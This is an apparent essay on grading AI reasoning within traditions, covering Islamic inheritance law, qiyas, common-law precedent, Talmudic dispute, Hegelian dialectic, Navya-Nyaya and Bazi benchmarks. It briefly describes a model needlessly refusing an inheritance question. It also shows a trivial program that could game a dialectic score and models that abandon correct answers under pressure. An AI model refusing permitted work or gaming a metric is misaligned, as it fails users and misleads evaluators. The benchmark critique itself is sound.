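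Schools can agree on both rules and still disagree about what the exception covers. If a husband kills his wife by accident, Hanafi, Shafi'i and Hanbali jurists bar him from inheriting. Maliki jurists let him inherit from her estate but give him no part of the compensation paid for her death.

A grader should therefore count a model as consistent if it first gives the husband half, then gives him nothing once it is told that he killed his wife. A model that refuses to answer the first question because he *might* have killed her misapplies the rule. The model also shouldn't change its answer when it is told something irrelevant, such as that the couple had quarrelled.

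### Analogy and precedent

Existing rules also don't cover every case. When their sources don't settle a case, most Sunni jurists use *qiyas*, or analogy, to apply the ruling from a case that the sources do settle. A *qiyas* has four parts, and the standard classroom example is about wine. Al-Abbas's advice to Umar about an inheritance has the same structure. He asked what Umar would do if a man died leaving six dirhams and owed three to one creditor and four to another. Umar agreed that he would divide the money into seven parts, and al-Abbas told him that the inheritance was the same.

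| Part | Wine and whisky | Creditors and heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | Wine, which the Qur'an forbids | Creditors whose claims exceed the debtor's money |
| New case | Whisky | A husband and two sisters whose shares exceed the estate |
| Shared legal reason (*'illah*) | It intoxicates | Several valid claims exceed the fund that must meet them |
| Ruling | Forbidden | Reduce every claim in proportion |

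Most of the difficulty is in identifying the *'illah*, the reason for the original ruling, because the ruling rarely includes it and two cases can be alike in many ways that do not matter. Islamweb cites the fourteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Qayyim, who thought that heirs resemble creditors in the relevant way. A Twelver jurist could reply that a debtor can promise more than he has, but God fixed the heirs' shares. Twelver jurists argue that God could not have assigned more than the whole of an estate, so on their view the shares never really exceeded it, and the supposed common reason is missing from the new case.

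Sunni jurists disagreed about how to establish an *'illah*. Robert Gleave describes two approaches in his foreword to Zysow's *The Economy of Certainty* (2013), a study of Islamic legal theory. Some jurists asked whether a proposed reason was appropriate, meaning that it seemed a fitting ground for the ruling. Hanafi jurists in Central Asia thought this far too personal and wanted evidence from revelation or consensus that the reason was effective in producing the ruling. An argument could therefore meet one jurist's standard but fail another's, even if both accepted its conclusion. Some jurists also held that a sound analogy can give way to an explicit text, a consensus or a stronger analogy, which makes *qiyas* defeasible as well.

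A grader can turn this into checks on a model's answer. She should first make sure that the school allows *qiyas* at all. Zahiri and Twelver jurists reject it, so even an excellent analogy gets no credit in an answer about Twelver law. If the school does allow it, she can ask whether an accepted source settles the original case, whether the model has shown by the school's own method that the reason it names is the right one, and whether that reason is present in the new case. Then she has to check whether anything overrides the result.

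Twelver jurists do use analogy (*qiyas*) when they argue with Sunnis. *Al-Ta'ib* reports one such argument against giving what is left of an estate to the nearest male relative. If a man leaves ten daughters and a son, the son takes a sixth, because a son counts as two daughters. If the man leaves a cousin instead of the son, the Sunni rule gives the daughters two-thirds and the cousin a third. The cousin, a more distant relative, gets twice as much as the son would have. The Twelvers object that this violates *qiyas*. Whether or not the argument succeeds, the jurists who made it were reasoning by a standard that their opponents accept and they reject.

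Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, argue from precedent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a trustee (someone who holds property for another person's benefit) wrongly gives the property to a recipient who does not know that anything is wrong. The court rules that someone who receives trust property in breach of trust and without paying for it must give it back. This rule is the binding part of the decision, which lawyers call its *ratio*.

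In a later case, another recipient has also paid nothing, but she has used the property as security for a loan. The ratio covers her, but the court may "distinguish" the earlier case and let her keep the property because she relied on the gift to her disadvantage. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old ratio, add another, and still support the result of the first case. Lower courts can distinguish the decisions of higher courts even though they cannot overrule them.

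A grader can check whether a model's argument stays within these limits. Suppose a model argues that the second recipient may keep the property because she acted in good faith. The first recipient also acted in good faith, and she lost. A court bound by the first decision may not distinguish the cases on that ground, because doing so would amount to saying that the first court was wrong. The argument would still sound sensible to someone who had not read the first case closely.

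Precedent and *qiyas* both raise the question of how broadly to describe a case. In one precedent, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail, and the manufacturer was liable to her although they had no contract. The decision could be read as covering only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that careless manufacture can make dangerous. The prohibition of wine raises the same question. Abu Hanifa confined the strictest ban to wine made from grapes and treated many other drinks as forbidden only in amounts that intoxicate, so even this classroom example depends on a reading that not all jurists accept.

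In *qiyas*, the original ruling comes from revelation or consensus, and a jurist cannot amend it, whereas a common-law court can narrow the ruling it started from. A model that "distinguished" a verse of the Qur'an as a judge distinguishes a precedent would be using the wrong tradition's method.

### Is there always a right answer?

The inheritance case has two correct answers because it involves two schools. In secular law, some countries let parents recover the cost of raising a healthy child born after a negligently performed sterilisation, and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that both rulings may be correct, each within its own body of doctrine. Evaluation is harder when qualified people disagree within a tradition. Many traditions have theories about how to treat such disagreement, and an evaluator who ignores them may impose one of her own.

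Muslim jurists debated whether every *mujtahid*, a jurist qualified to work out rulings from the sources, is correct. *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023) suggests that the real issue was whether a right answer exists where the revealed sources are unclear. Most scholars held that God knows one correct answer and that jurists cannot be certain of having found it. They often cited a hadith in which a judge who strives for the right answer earns two rewards for reaching it and one for missing it. A minority, including the eleventh-century theologian al-Ghazali, held that no such answer exists and that every qualified jurist who follows the evidence is correct.

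Anchassi and Gleave (2024) observe in *Is Every Mujtahid Correct?* that both theories left room for legitimate disagreement. In the case of the grandfather and the brother, the majority theory holds that either the Hanafi or the Shafi'i division is mistaken in God's sight, though nobody can be sure which, while the minority theory holds that neither is. A grader marking an answer about Hanafi law gives the same mark in either case. A division that is wrong in both schools is not correct under either theory, since even al-Ghazali's side required a qualified jurist and an answer that the evidence supports.

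The theories give different answers when a user asks which school is right. A model that replies that all the schools are equally correct takes the minority side of an old dispute, even though the reply sounds neutral. It would be safer to say that each division is correct by its own school's rules, and that jurists disagree about whether only one of them can be right before God.

The minority theory is also hard to reconcile with *qiyas*, or analogical reasoning. If no right answer exists before the jurist reaches one, it is not obvious what he is looking for when he tries to identify the reason behind a ruling (its *'illah*). *Methodological Implications of al-Ghazali's View on the Truth and Fallacy of Ijtihad* argues that al-Ghazali's position conflicts with his own account of how to establish an *'illah*, and that he unwittingly helped the case of Ibn Hazm, a Zahiri who rejected analogy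 altogether.

Legal philosophers in the twentieth century had a similar argument. Hart held that legal rules have an "open texture". A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a car, but it may not settle whether a bicycle or a toy car is banned, and a judge who has to decide must then use discretion. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that judges in hard cases are still looking for what the law already requires. He thought they should decide by the principles that best fit and justify the legal system as a whole, and that this almost always yields a right answer, even when able lawyers cannot agree on it and no one can prove it.

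One of Dworkin's main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather, whose will left him most of the estate. New York's statute on wills, unlike Iran's code, had no express rule against inheriting from someone you murdered, and two of the seven judges thought Palmer should inherit. The majority refused, on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin thought that principle was part of the law before the court mentioned it. Hart later accepted that principles can belong to the law, but he still thought that settled law leaves some cases undecided.

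A grader may have to take a position on this when a model answers that the law is unsettled. That answer can be complete and correct if Hart is right, but if Dworkin is right, it usually describes the state of lawyers' opinions and leaves the question open. Dworkin also argued that "there is no right answer" is itself a claim about the law and needs an argument just as "the defendant is liable" does. A grader can accept this point without accepting the rest of his theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia, which rejects the assumption that every case has one correct outcome, mentions two such arguments: the opposing considerations may be equally strong, or nobody may be able to rank them rationally. A model that answers that the law is unsettled should therefore be able to explain why, and if it is merely unsure, it should say so instead.

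In the Talmud, the central text of rabbinic law, an opinion can have standing without being the law. According to a story in tractate Eruvin (13b), the schools of Hillel and Shammai argued for three years, each insisting that the law was on its side. A voice from heaven then declared that "these and those are the words of the living God", but that the law follows Hillel. According to the Talmud, this was because Hillel's followers were gentle and modest, and taught their opponents' views before their own. So a model that presents Shammai's ruling as the law has made a mistake, and so has one that dismisses it as worthless. The story does not make both rulings binding at once, and it differs from traditions such as Hegelian dialectic, in which contradiction has a role in the reasoning itself.

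In a story in Bava Metzia (59b), Rabbi Eliezer held that an oven built in sections with sand between them, known as the oven of Akhnai, could not become ritually impure. The other sages disagreed. When his arguments did not persuade them, he called for miracles. A carob tree moved, a stream ran backwards, the walls of the study hall leaned, and a heavenly voice announced that he was right about the law. Rabbi Joshua answered by quoting Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah later explained that the Torah had already been given at Sinai, and that it requires judges to follow the majority. According to the story, God laughed and admitted that his children had defeated him.

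A model that called the oven pure because God agreed with Rabbi Eliezer would be wrong by the standards of this story. God does agree with him in the story, but that is not the kind of reason that settles the law. Yet a heavenly voice did apparently settle the dispute between Hillel and Shammai. One answer from the Tosafists, a group of medieval commentators, was that Hillel's school already had the majority, so the voice supported the ordinary rule, whereas the voice that backed Rabbi Eliezer went against it. A grader who knew only one of the stories could easily misjudge an answer that relied on the other.

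Rabbinic tradition also expected judges to argue well for conclusions they knew to be wrong. Leviticus lists eight creeping creatures whose dead bodies make people impure. In Sanhedrin 17a, Rav Yehuda reports Rav's teaching that only someone who can show from the Torah that such a creature is pure should sit on the high court. The same page gives a rule that the accused goes free if all the judges vote to convict in a capital case. The reason given is that a court should wait overnight to look for a defence, and these judges would no longer be looking.

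Rav then attempts the proof himself. A snake kills, and so adds to the world's impurity by creating corpses, yet its own body does not convey impurity. A creeping creature that does not kill should therefore have an even stronger claim to be pure. Rabbinic law recognises this kind of inference, from a stronger case to a weaker one. The Talmud rejects the argument because a thorn can also kill, and nobody thinks this affects whether a thorn is impure, so killing was never the relevant feature. If an evaluator asks a model for the best case that a dead mouse is pure, Rav's argument deserves good marks, and better ones if the model also finds the flaw. The correct answer is still that a dead mouse is impure when a user asks about its status under rabbinic law.

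## Judging reasoning that gives contradiction a role

Rav could argue that a dead mouse is pure without concluding that it is both pure and impure, but some philosophers accept conclusions of that form. The German philosopher G.W.F. Hegel wrote in the early nineteenth century that a moving body is "here and not here" at the same moment. Karl Marx adopted much of Hegel's method, known as dialectic, and Marxists still write about the contradictions of capitalism. Marking every contradiction as a mistake would fail faithful accounts of Hegel and Marx, but accepting every contradiction would leave a grader little basis for failing any answer.

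### Why one contradiction can ruin an argument

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement. Logicians call this rule the principle of explosion, and the argument for it takes three lines. Let A be "the arrow is here" and B be "Hegel was born in Peru".

1. A and not-A.
2. A or B, because line 1 says that A is true.
3. B, because line 1 also says that A is not true, which leaves only B.

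The argument works for any statement B. In 1940 the philosopher Karl Popper used it against dialectic, arguing that anyone who accepts contradictions must accept every statement, and that science would then break down.

A logic is paraconsistent if explosion fails in it. *Dialectic and Dialetheic* (Priest, 1989) describes one in which a sentence can be true, false or both. "Not-A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. "A or B" is true if either part is true, and false if both parts are false. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are. Suppose A is both true and false, while B is only false.

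| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
| A | true and false |
| not-A | true and false |
| A and not-A | true and false |
| A or B | true and false |
| B | false only |

The first two lines of the argument are still true, but line 3 is not. In classical logic, not-A rules out A and leaves B. In Priest's logic, A can be both true and false, so B does not follow. Defeasible rules avoid the problem by letting the stronger rule remove one of the two conflicting conclusions, whereas Priest's logic keeps both.

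The step in line 3 is not valid in general in Priest's logic, which is a drawback because people use it in everyday reasoning. Someone who knows that her keys are in the drawer or in her coat, and finds that they are not in the drawer, will use it to conclude that they are in her coat. Priest replies that classical logic still works wherever the situation is consistent, and that dialecticians have usually expected contradictions only where something is changing. Marx could therefore complain that Adam Smith "contradicts what he started the whole investigation with", and a grader can make the same complaint about a model that gives two different dates for Hegel's death.

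### Did Hegel mean it literally?

Priest argues in the essay that a logician can take what Hegel wrote about motion at face value, though he does not argue that Hegel was right. On that reading, if the arrow is at rest, "the arrow is here" is simply true. If it is moving, it occupies the spot but has already started to leave, so the sentence is both true and false.

Priest's main evidence is historical. Immanuel Kant gave pairs of arguments with contradictory conclusions, for example that the world has a beginning and that it has none. Kant thought these contradictions arose in our reasoning when we applied concepts beyond anything we could experience. Hegel accused him of "an excessive tenderness for the things of the world" and held that the contradictions were in the world too. Kant's contradictions were logical ones, so Priest concludes that Hegel's were as well.

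The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hegel's Dialectics* (2016) reports the opposing view of Dieter Wandschneider, who is sympathetic to Hegel but accepts Popper's logic. Hegel's *Science of Logic* starts with Being, the thought of pure presence. Because this thought has no further content, Being turns out to be no different from Nothing. Wandschneider answers that the two concepts are alike in having no content but differ in that one means presence and the other absence. On this view, they no more produce a contradiction than a door that is red on the outside and white on the inside.

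Priest replies that critics tend to assume there must be two respects because they have already ruled out true contradictions. He concedes that some of the dialecticians' examples stop being contradictions once someone spells out the respects. Wandschneider's analysis works well for Being and Nothing but less well for motion, because Hegel expressly denies that by motion he means being here at one moment and there at another. Wandschneider also says that he is not offering a faithful interpretation of Hegel's text, so his analysis is weak evidence of what Hegel meant. hegelpd's *Is Hegel a Dialetheist?* raises the same doubt about Priest, saying that his work is not an interpretation of Hegel's notion of contradiction. That seems unfair to Priest's 1989 essay, which argues in detail from Hegel's remarks about his predecessors.

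A grader should give credit for either reading if the answer supports it with evidence from the text, but should mark down an answer that presents either one as undisputed.

### Can a dialectician lose an argument?

Hirsch (2021), in *Marxism, logic, and the law of the tendency*, complains that dialecticians can never be proved wrong, because if an opponent proves not-p, they can accept the proof and go on asserting p. Hirsch adds that dialectic has no rules for when one statement follows from another, so nobody can rely on its deductions.

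Hirsch knows about paraconsistent logics but describes them as tools for handling unreliable information without implying that reality is contradictory. That is wrong about Priest, who designed his logic for contradictions he believes are true. The complaint about losing arguments is harder to answer. Priest's logic allows someone to hold both p and not-p but does not specify when they should. A grader can ask for a separate argument for each side, as Hegel gives when he moves from Being to Nothing. A model earns no credit if it answers an objection only by calling both claims dialectically true.

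Many Marxist arguments also contain no contradictions, and a grader can check them in the ordinary way. Marx argued that the rate of profit tends to fall under capitalism. Let V be what firms spend on wages, C their other costs of production, such as machinery, and S the surplus value that they get from their workers' labour. Then:

rate of profit = S / (C + V) = (S/V) / (C/V + 1)

As firms mechanise, C/V rises. If S/V stays at 2 while C/V goes from 3 to 39, the rate of profit falls from 50% to 5%. But if S/V rises to 20 over the same period, the rate is still 50%.

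Hirsch shows that the end of capitalism follows from four assumptions: C/V rises without limit, S/V has a ceiling, wages stay above zero, and capitalism cannot continue below some minimum rate of profit. Hirsch doubts the first because firms can raise productivity by training workers instead of buying machines, and the second because workers with very good machines might produce ever more relative to their wages. A model that gives the derivation with all four assumptions has reasoned correctly, whether or not capitalism will actually end. If the model leaves out the ceiling on S/V, its conclusion does not follow, and a Marxist grader should mark it down just as Hirsch would.

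### Errors that a grader can still mark

Hegel set demanding standards for his own method. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a concept at first seems stable, then passes into its opposite because its own definition is one-sided. A further concept then unites the two. Becoming, for example, unites Being and Nothing as the passage of each into the other. Hegel's word for this step is *aufheben*, which means both to cancel and to preserve. Becoming replaces Being and Nothing but cannot be defined without them.

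By these standards, an arbitrary opposition is an error. Hegel wrote that in his method "nothing extraneous is introduced". In his best-known example, a master fails by his own standard. He enslaves another person because he needs recognition, but he cannot get the recognition he wants from someone he has dehumanised. Meanwhile the slave, who has to work, gains control over the world and becomes aware of his own freedom. A model explaining this argument would misstate it by saying that the master's position fails because slavery is wrong. That is a good reason to oppose slavery, but it comes from outside the master's position.

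A model also makes an error if its synthesis drops one side. It might keep only Being, or suggest a compromise in which things have a bit of each side. Hegel complained about people who reported only half of such a result, because that half "is just as false as it is true".

Misreported texts are the easiest errors to check. Hegel never used the terms thesis, antithesis and synthesis to describe his own philosophy, though many people summarise his method that way. The terms come from Johann Gottlieb Fichte, and Hegel criticised the mechanical use of threefold patterns as "a lifeless schema". A model that attributes this description to Hegel himself is wrong. Using the triad to interpret him is more defensible, since respectable scholars do so, but the pattern often fits badly. For example, the section of the *Logic* on Cognition has only two parts, and the concept of Purpose takes at least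 four stages to develop.

A model can also confuse Hegel with Marx. On Priest's reading, the contradiction between spirit and nature remains in Hegel's final stage, where spirit comes to understand it. In Marx's final stage, communism removes the contradiction between labour and capital.

Graders can also be too strict if they insist on a formal "A and not-A" at every step, because many of Hegel's oppositions are not strict contradictions. The German verb *entgegensetzen*, which translators render as "oppose", literally means to set one thing over against another.

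### Scoring thesis, antithesis and synthesis

Researchers have built tests on the triad, though mostly to study reasoning in general. In *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, Abbasloo (2026) tested 21 models on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (MMLU). The model's first answer to a question is the thesis. A second copy of the model then argues for a different answer, the antithesis. The first copy reads the objection and answers again, and Abbasloo counts the new answer as the synthesis.

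The dialectic score, DS, combines two results:

DS = p_S × (λ + (1 − λ) × p_OC^γ)

Here p_S is the share of final answers that are correct, and p_OC is the share of questions on which the antithesis gives a different answer from the thesis. The parameter λ sets how much of the score a model keeps if its antithesis never differs from its thesis, and γ sets how steeply the rest depends on p_OC. Abbasloo used λ = 0.7 and γ = 1.

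Suppose a model answers 200 questions. Its final answer is correct on 160, so p_S is 0.80, and its antithesis differs from its thesis on 100, so p_OC is 0.50. Its score is 0.80 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.50) = 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68. With the same final answers, it would have scored 0.56 if its antithesis had never differed from its thesis and 0.80 if it always had.

These are some of the results on GSM8K, in percentages:

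| Model | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Antithesis differs | DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 92.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 96.8 | 81.6 | 92.5 | 79.7 |
| o3-mini | 96.1 | 91.6 | 29.4 | 72.2 |
| Phi-4 | 94.2 | 84.5 | 35.2 | 68.1 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4 | 56.2 | 85.2 | 53.7 |

All 21 models were less accurate after the exchange than before it on both tests. GPT-5-chat lost 40 points on problems it had nearly always solved on the first attempt. Abbasloo interprets these drops as a sign of fragile reasoning that ordinary accuracy scores don't show.

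The prompts suggest a simpler explanation. They instruct the second copy to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it thinks the answer is correct, and the first copy to "update your answer" in light of the objection. When the first answer is right, any different answer must be wrong, so the test mostly measures whether a model can keep a correct answer when a confident critic attacks it. That is useful to measure, because models that give in so easily are a problem for anyone who relies on them. It has little to do with dialectic, though, because Hegel's synthesis has to preserve something from both sides, and a wrong answer to a sum should just be discarded.

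A trivial program could get a high dialectic score without reconciling anything. It would solve each problem, add one to its answer to produce an objection, then ignore the objection and repeat its first answer. Its antithesis would always differ from its thesis, so its dialectic score would equal its ordinary accuracy. If it solved 95% of the problems, it would outscore all 21 models on GSM8K.

The score also depends on which model writes the objections. When Abbasloo had other models write them, GPT-5's final accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.4 to 14 points. Abbasloo acknowledges that p_OC counts an opposition even if it is shallow or irrelevant, and that no human expert judged whether the syntheses showed any insight.

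Abdali, Solodko and colleagues (2025) stay closer to Hegel in *Self-reflecting Large Language Models*. Their co-author Julie Maybee, a philosopher, wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on Hegel's dialectics. They prompt a model to imagine someone who has noticed a defect in a view, and to produce an opposed view that corrects it. The model must then find a third view that explains how the first two agree and differ. A model that followed these instructions could not pick an opposition at random or simply choose one of the two views.

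The team tested its Hegelian method with five models on mathematics and general knowledge, and compared it with Self-refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own answer without any Hegelian structure. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of reworded school problems, GPT-4o scored 88.4% with the Hegelian method and 85.2% with Self-refine. Two other models gained more over Self-refine. Qwen3-8B rose from 58.5% to 65.8% on a set of problems with harder numbers, and GPT-4o-mini rose from 70.9% to 77.0% on GSM-Symbolic and from 62.7% to 67.3% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All other gains were under four points, and Self-refine did slightly better in two cases. The researchers ran their method with two settings for randomness and reported the better result for each test, which slightly favours their method. On GSM8K, Qwen 2.5-7B scored 90.7% with one setting and 89.5% with the other, compared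 with 89.8% for Self-refine.

Both studies tested Phi-4 on GSM8K. Its accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 84.5% under Abbasloo's procedure. With the procedure of Abdali and colleagues, it scored 95.4%, slightly above the 94.9% it scored with worked examples and no dialectic. The prompts probably explain the different results better than Phi-4's understanding of dialectic does, since Abbasloo's prompts demanded an objection no matter what, while those of Abdali and colleagues asked for a real defect.

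So a rise or fall in accuracy on ordinary questions is very weak evidence about a model's competence in dialectic. Abdali and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They admit that the steps in their method do not follow from one another by logical necessity, that the model chooses the opposing perspective arbitrarily, and that the unified view is always consistent, whereas Hegel could leave a statement true from one perspective and false from another.

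Their formal conditions for a synthesis are also too weak to enforce Hegel's standard. The synthesis must be consistent, keep whatever the two sides have in common, and go beyond each of them. A model could meet all three by repeating its original view and adding one unrelated claim, even though the opposition contributed nothing to the result.

To test dialectic directly, an evaluator could give a model one of Hegel's concepts and two possible oppositions, and ask which arises from the concept's own definition. An expert could then check the model's explanation against Hegel's text. Neither study ran a test like this.

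### Marxism as an exam subject

Chinese exam suites do test knowledge of a dialectical tradition. C-Eval, a 2023 benchmark of nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions, includes Marxism among its 52 subjects. The subject is named after a compulsory university course on the basic principles of Marxism. Each question has four options. A few sample questions come with explanations that evaluators can include in a prompt, but a model's score depends only on the letters it chooses.

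An invented question in this style might ask for the fundamental contradiction of capitalism. The textbook answer is the contradiction between socialised production and private ownership, in which thousands of people make goods together but a few own the results. Priest, discussing Marx's early writings, instead calls the opposition between labour and capital the fundamental one. If both were among the options, the answer key would accept only the textbook's choice, and a model that drew accurately on the early manuscripts could be marked wrong.

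The question becomes fair if it names the textbook, just as a question about the sale of a car becomes fair if it names the Shafi'i school. Even then, a model can choose the right option by remembering a phrase. The score measures how well the model reports one school of Marxism. A model could score well without being able to work out a contradiction in an institution the textbook never mentions, or even knowing why the one in the question counts as a contradiction.

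### Navya-Nyaya and the grounded rule

Navya-Nyaya ("new Nyaya") is a school of Indian logic that grew out of the much older Nyaya tradition. Its central text is Gangesa's fourteenth-century *Tattvacintamani*. Its logicians treat a contradictory reason as a fallacy, so they are closer to Popper than to Hegel on this point. They also require more than classical validity, which an argument can have even when its premises are absurd, as in "All fish can sing, and Bob is a fish, so Bob can sing." A Nyaya argument must rest on an accepted source of knowledge, and its general rule needs a concrete example.

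Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, trained language models to reason in this way with a six-phase method. One of the study's puzzles shows how the phases work. Alice, Bob and Carol have a cat, a dog and a fish, one pet each. Alice does not have the cat, and Bob has the dog. Who has the cat?

1. **Doubt.** The model says what is uncertain and why. Here, several people could own the same pet.
2. **Sources of knowledge.** It sorts its evidence into perception, inference, comparison and testimony. Sathish counts the facts stated in the puzzle as perception, and general principles of logic as testimony.
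3. **Five-part argument.** It argues for its answer in a fixed order, set out below.
4. **Counterfactual test.** It assumes the opposite and looks for an absurdity. If Carol did not have the cat, nobody would.
5. **Fallacy check.** It looks for five kinds of bad reason, such as one that proves the opposite or one that needs as much proof as the conclusion.
6. **Conclusion.** It declares the answer to be knowledge, or only a hypothesis that needs more evidence.

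The five-part argument for Carol might run as follows:

| Part | In the puzzle |
|---|---|
| Thesis | Carol has the cat. |
| Reason | Neither Alice nor Bob has it. |
| Rule and example | Wherever all candidates but one are ruled out, the one left is the answer. For instance, if one of three people sits by the window and two of them do not, the third does. |
| Application | One of these three has the cat, and it is not Alice or Bob. |
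| Conclusion | Therefore Carol has the cat. |

A grader can check each part separately, which is much harder to do with dialectic. A model that gives the example about the window without the rule has shown one case but given no reason to extend it to others. Giving the rule without an example would satisfy a classical logician but not a Nyaya logician.

Sathish used 20 worked logic puzzles to train a model with 3 billion parameters and 55 to train one with 8 billion, holding back part of each set for validation. Training the larger model took 17 minutes and cost about 71 cents. Sathish checked separately whether the form and the answers were correct. For form, a program checked that all six phases were present and complete, and that the argument contained a rule worded "Wherever X, there is Y". For answers, Sathish compared the model's conclusion with the known solution.

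Both models produced the correct form on 4 of 10 test problems. Some answers left out the fallacy check, and others invented a type of doubt. According to the headline result, the smaller model got 5 of the 10 answers right and the larger one got all 10, so the larger model would seem to have learned to reason before it learned the format.

The study's other figures do not support that. Its breakdown by type of problem lists one correct answer out of three on puzzles like the one about pets, two out of two on set problems, one out of two on longer deductions, and none on the remaining three, for a total of 4 out of 10. Sathish also says in one place that form and correctness went together perfectly, and in another that they were unrelated. A separate comparison showed no improvement in the larger model, which got 40% of answers right both before and after training, though the researcher had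 cut the outputs short, which may have hidden an improvement. Two of the ten test problems have the labels of examples from the training collection, though those examples may have been held back from training.

Even correct form would not have shown good Nyaya reasoning. To illustrate the counterfactual test, Sathish supposes that a model has concluded that Alice has the cat. The model assumes that she does not, infers that nobody has it, and takes this absurdity as confirmation that she does. In the puzzle above, the format program would accept the same passage because its form is right, even though it defends the wrong answer, since Carol could have the cat.

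Sathish wrote a rubric that marks the quality of each phase out of ten, on things like whether the counterfactual test actually tests the conclusion, but never applied it to the test answers. An expert in Nyaya would also have needed to check the rubric and the teaching material behind it, because a model that learned this material perfectly would have learned some mistakes. Sathish gives "smoke implies fire" as an inference from cause to effect, but fire causes smoke, so by the study's own definitions the inference runs from effect to cause. The worked examples and the prompt also list different names for three of the five fallacies.

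## Deciding what a high score should mean

Sathish could check a model's answer to the puzzle about pets against a known solution. Most questions about a tradition have no such solution, so an evaluator has to choose what the answer key will record. The meaning of a high score depends on that choice, and some choices produce scores that have little to do with whether the model reasoned correctly.

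### Four kinds of answer key

An evaluator could write any of these keys for the car dealer's question:

| Kind of key | What it records | Entry for the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| Text | What an authoritative text says | A seller must own the goods or act as the owner's proxy. |
| Practitioner | What qualified practitioners conclude | This sale would be void. |
| Outcome | What later happened in the world | The customer got the car on Friday and was happy with it. |
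| Adherent | What a faithful adherent would say | Don't do it, and trust God to provide for you. |

An evaluator can test internal correctness only with the text key and the practitioner key. The text key is for checking whether a model reports a rule correctly, and the practitioner key is for checking whether it applies the rule correctly to a new case. Practitioners' conclusions belong in a key because practitioners reach them by the tradition's methods.

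The outcome is irrelevant to the dealer's question, because the sale would be void under Shafi'i law even if it turned out well for everyone. A court's judgment is a partial exception, since it is both an event and a practitioner's conclusion. The adherent's reply contains good advice by the standards of the faith, but a lawyer could leave out the part about trusting God without making a mistake about the law of sale.

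It helps to ask how a well-informed non-believer would score. Raz's Catholic friend, the expert in rabbinical law, should do as well as an equally learned rabbi against a text key or a practitioner key. Their learning might not help either of them against an outcome key. The friend would lose marks against an adherent key if he answered as a Catholic instead of imitating an Orthodox Jew.

### What the fortune-tellers' key records

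Bazi, or "eight characters", is a Chinese system of astrology. A practitioner converts the year, month, day and hour of a person's birth into four pairs of symbols, called pillars. She then judges the balance of five elements in this chart, works out how it interacts with the current decade and year, and draws conclusions about matters such as marriage, money and health. Someone who thinks Bazi can't predict anything can still recognise that some readings follow its rules and others don't.

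*BaziQA-Benchmark* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 200 questions from the Global Fortune-teller Competition, 40 from each year from 2021 to 2025. Each year's set covers eight people, with five questions about each and four options per question. The models were given finished charts and only had to interpret them. Average scores ranged from 32.1% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36.7% for DeepSeek-Chat-V3, compared with 25% for guessing.

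If the answer key records how expert practitioners read the charts, these scores show that the models are poor at Bazi, but if it records what happened to the eight people, the models could be poor or excellent at it. Chen and Liu say that experienced practitioners wrote the questions and that "official answer keys" exist, but they do not explain how the competition decided which answers were right.

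The contest probably marks answers against what happened in each person's life, rather than by the rules of Bazi. The best evidence is a magazine interview, *Fortune Teller Ms. Ng*, in which Yu talks to the winner of the fifth contest. The winner explains that contestants study seven people's lives and answer five questions about each, on "what happened to the person in a certain year". She doesn't use Bazi herself, but Zi Wei Dou Shu, a different system of Chinese astrology. It would be unlikely for both kinds of astrologer to be able to win if the contest marked answers by the rules of Bazi.

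The answer key almost certainly records life events, and human scores are further evidence of this. In *BaZi-Based Character Simulation Benchmark*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that their own system got 60% of the 2024 questions right, matching that year's third-place contestant. If the key recorded practitioners' usual conclusions, a top practitioner would probably score higher than that. The organisers could have changed the rules since Ms. Ng won, roughly a decade before the competitions in BaziQA, but the format is nearly the same.

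### How a flawless reading can score at chance

Suppose that Bazi charts have no connection with people's lives, and that a perfect practitioner answers the four-option questions by the rules. Let p be the share of charts that point to a given option, and q the share of people for whom that option is true. Her expected score is:

expected score = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + p₃q₃ + p₄q₄

If the charts point to each option equally often, every p is 0.25. The four values of q add up to 1, so her expected score is 25%, the same as guessing.

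A model that knew no Bazi and ignored the chart could outscore the perfect practitioner. Suppose each question is about when someone married, and the four options are true of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15% of people. A model that always chose the most common answer would score 40%, which is 15 points higher than the practitioner's score.

Something like this probably explains why the models in BaziQA beat chance. Chen and Liu take the scores as a sign that the questions contain structure models can learn, and they report that luck would produce such results less than once in ten million times. That figure must count repeated attempts at the same questions as separate evidence, because someone guessing the answers to 200 questions would match the weakest model's 32% about one time in 70. Their other calculation, which compares the five yearly averages, is more cautious and still puts every model above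 the 25% expected from chance, but the models could have done that by choosing the answers that describe likely lives.

Chen and Liu also had models follow a practitioner's order of work: assess the whole chart, rank the interactions between symbols, and only then map them to events. If the answer key rewarded good method, this should have helped fairly consistently. On the 2025 questions, DeepSeek-R1 gained 15 points on careers and lost 20 on personality. Much of that is noise because the set has only 40 questions, but the results don't suggest that better procedure leads to better scores.

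### Swapping the birthdays

Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, Celebrity 50, has 488 multiple-choice questions about the lives of 50 well-known people, most born around 1940. Alibaba's Qwen model gathered the biographies and wrote the questions, which the researchers checked, so the answer key is openly based on life outcomes. They tested three models in two ways, first with only the Bazi features of each chart and then inside a system that adds several stages of Bazi interpretation. As a control, they repeated both tests with another person's birthday in place of the right one.

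| Model | Plain, right birthday | Plain, wrong birthday | System, right birthday | System, wrong birthday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.3% | 42.5% | 51.2% | 40.6% |
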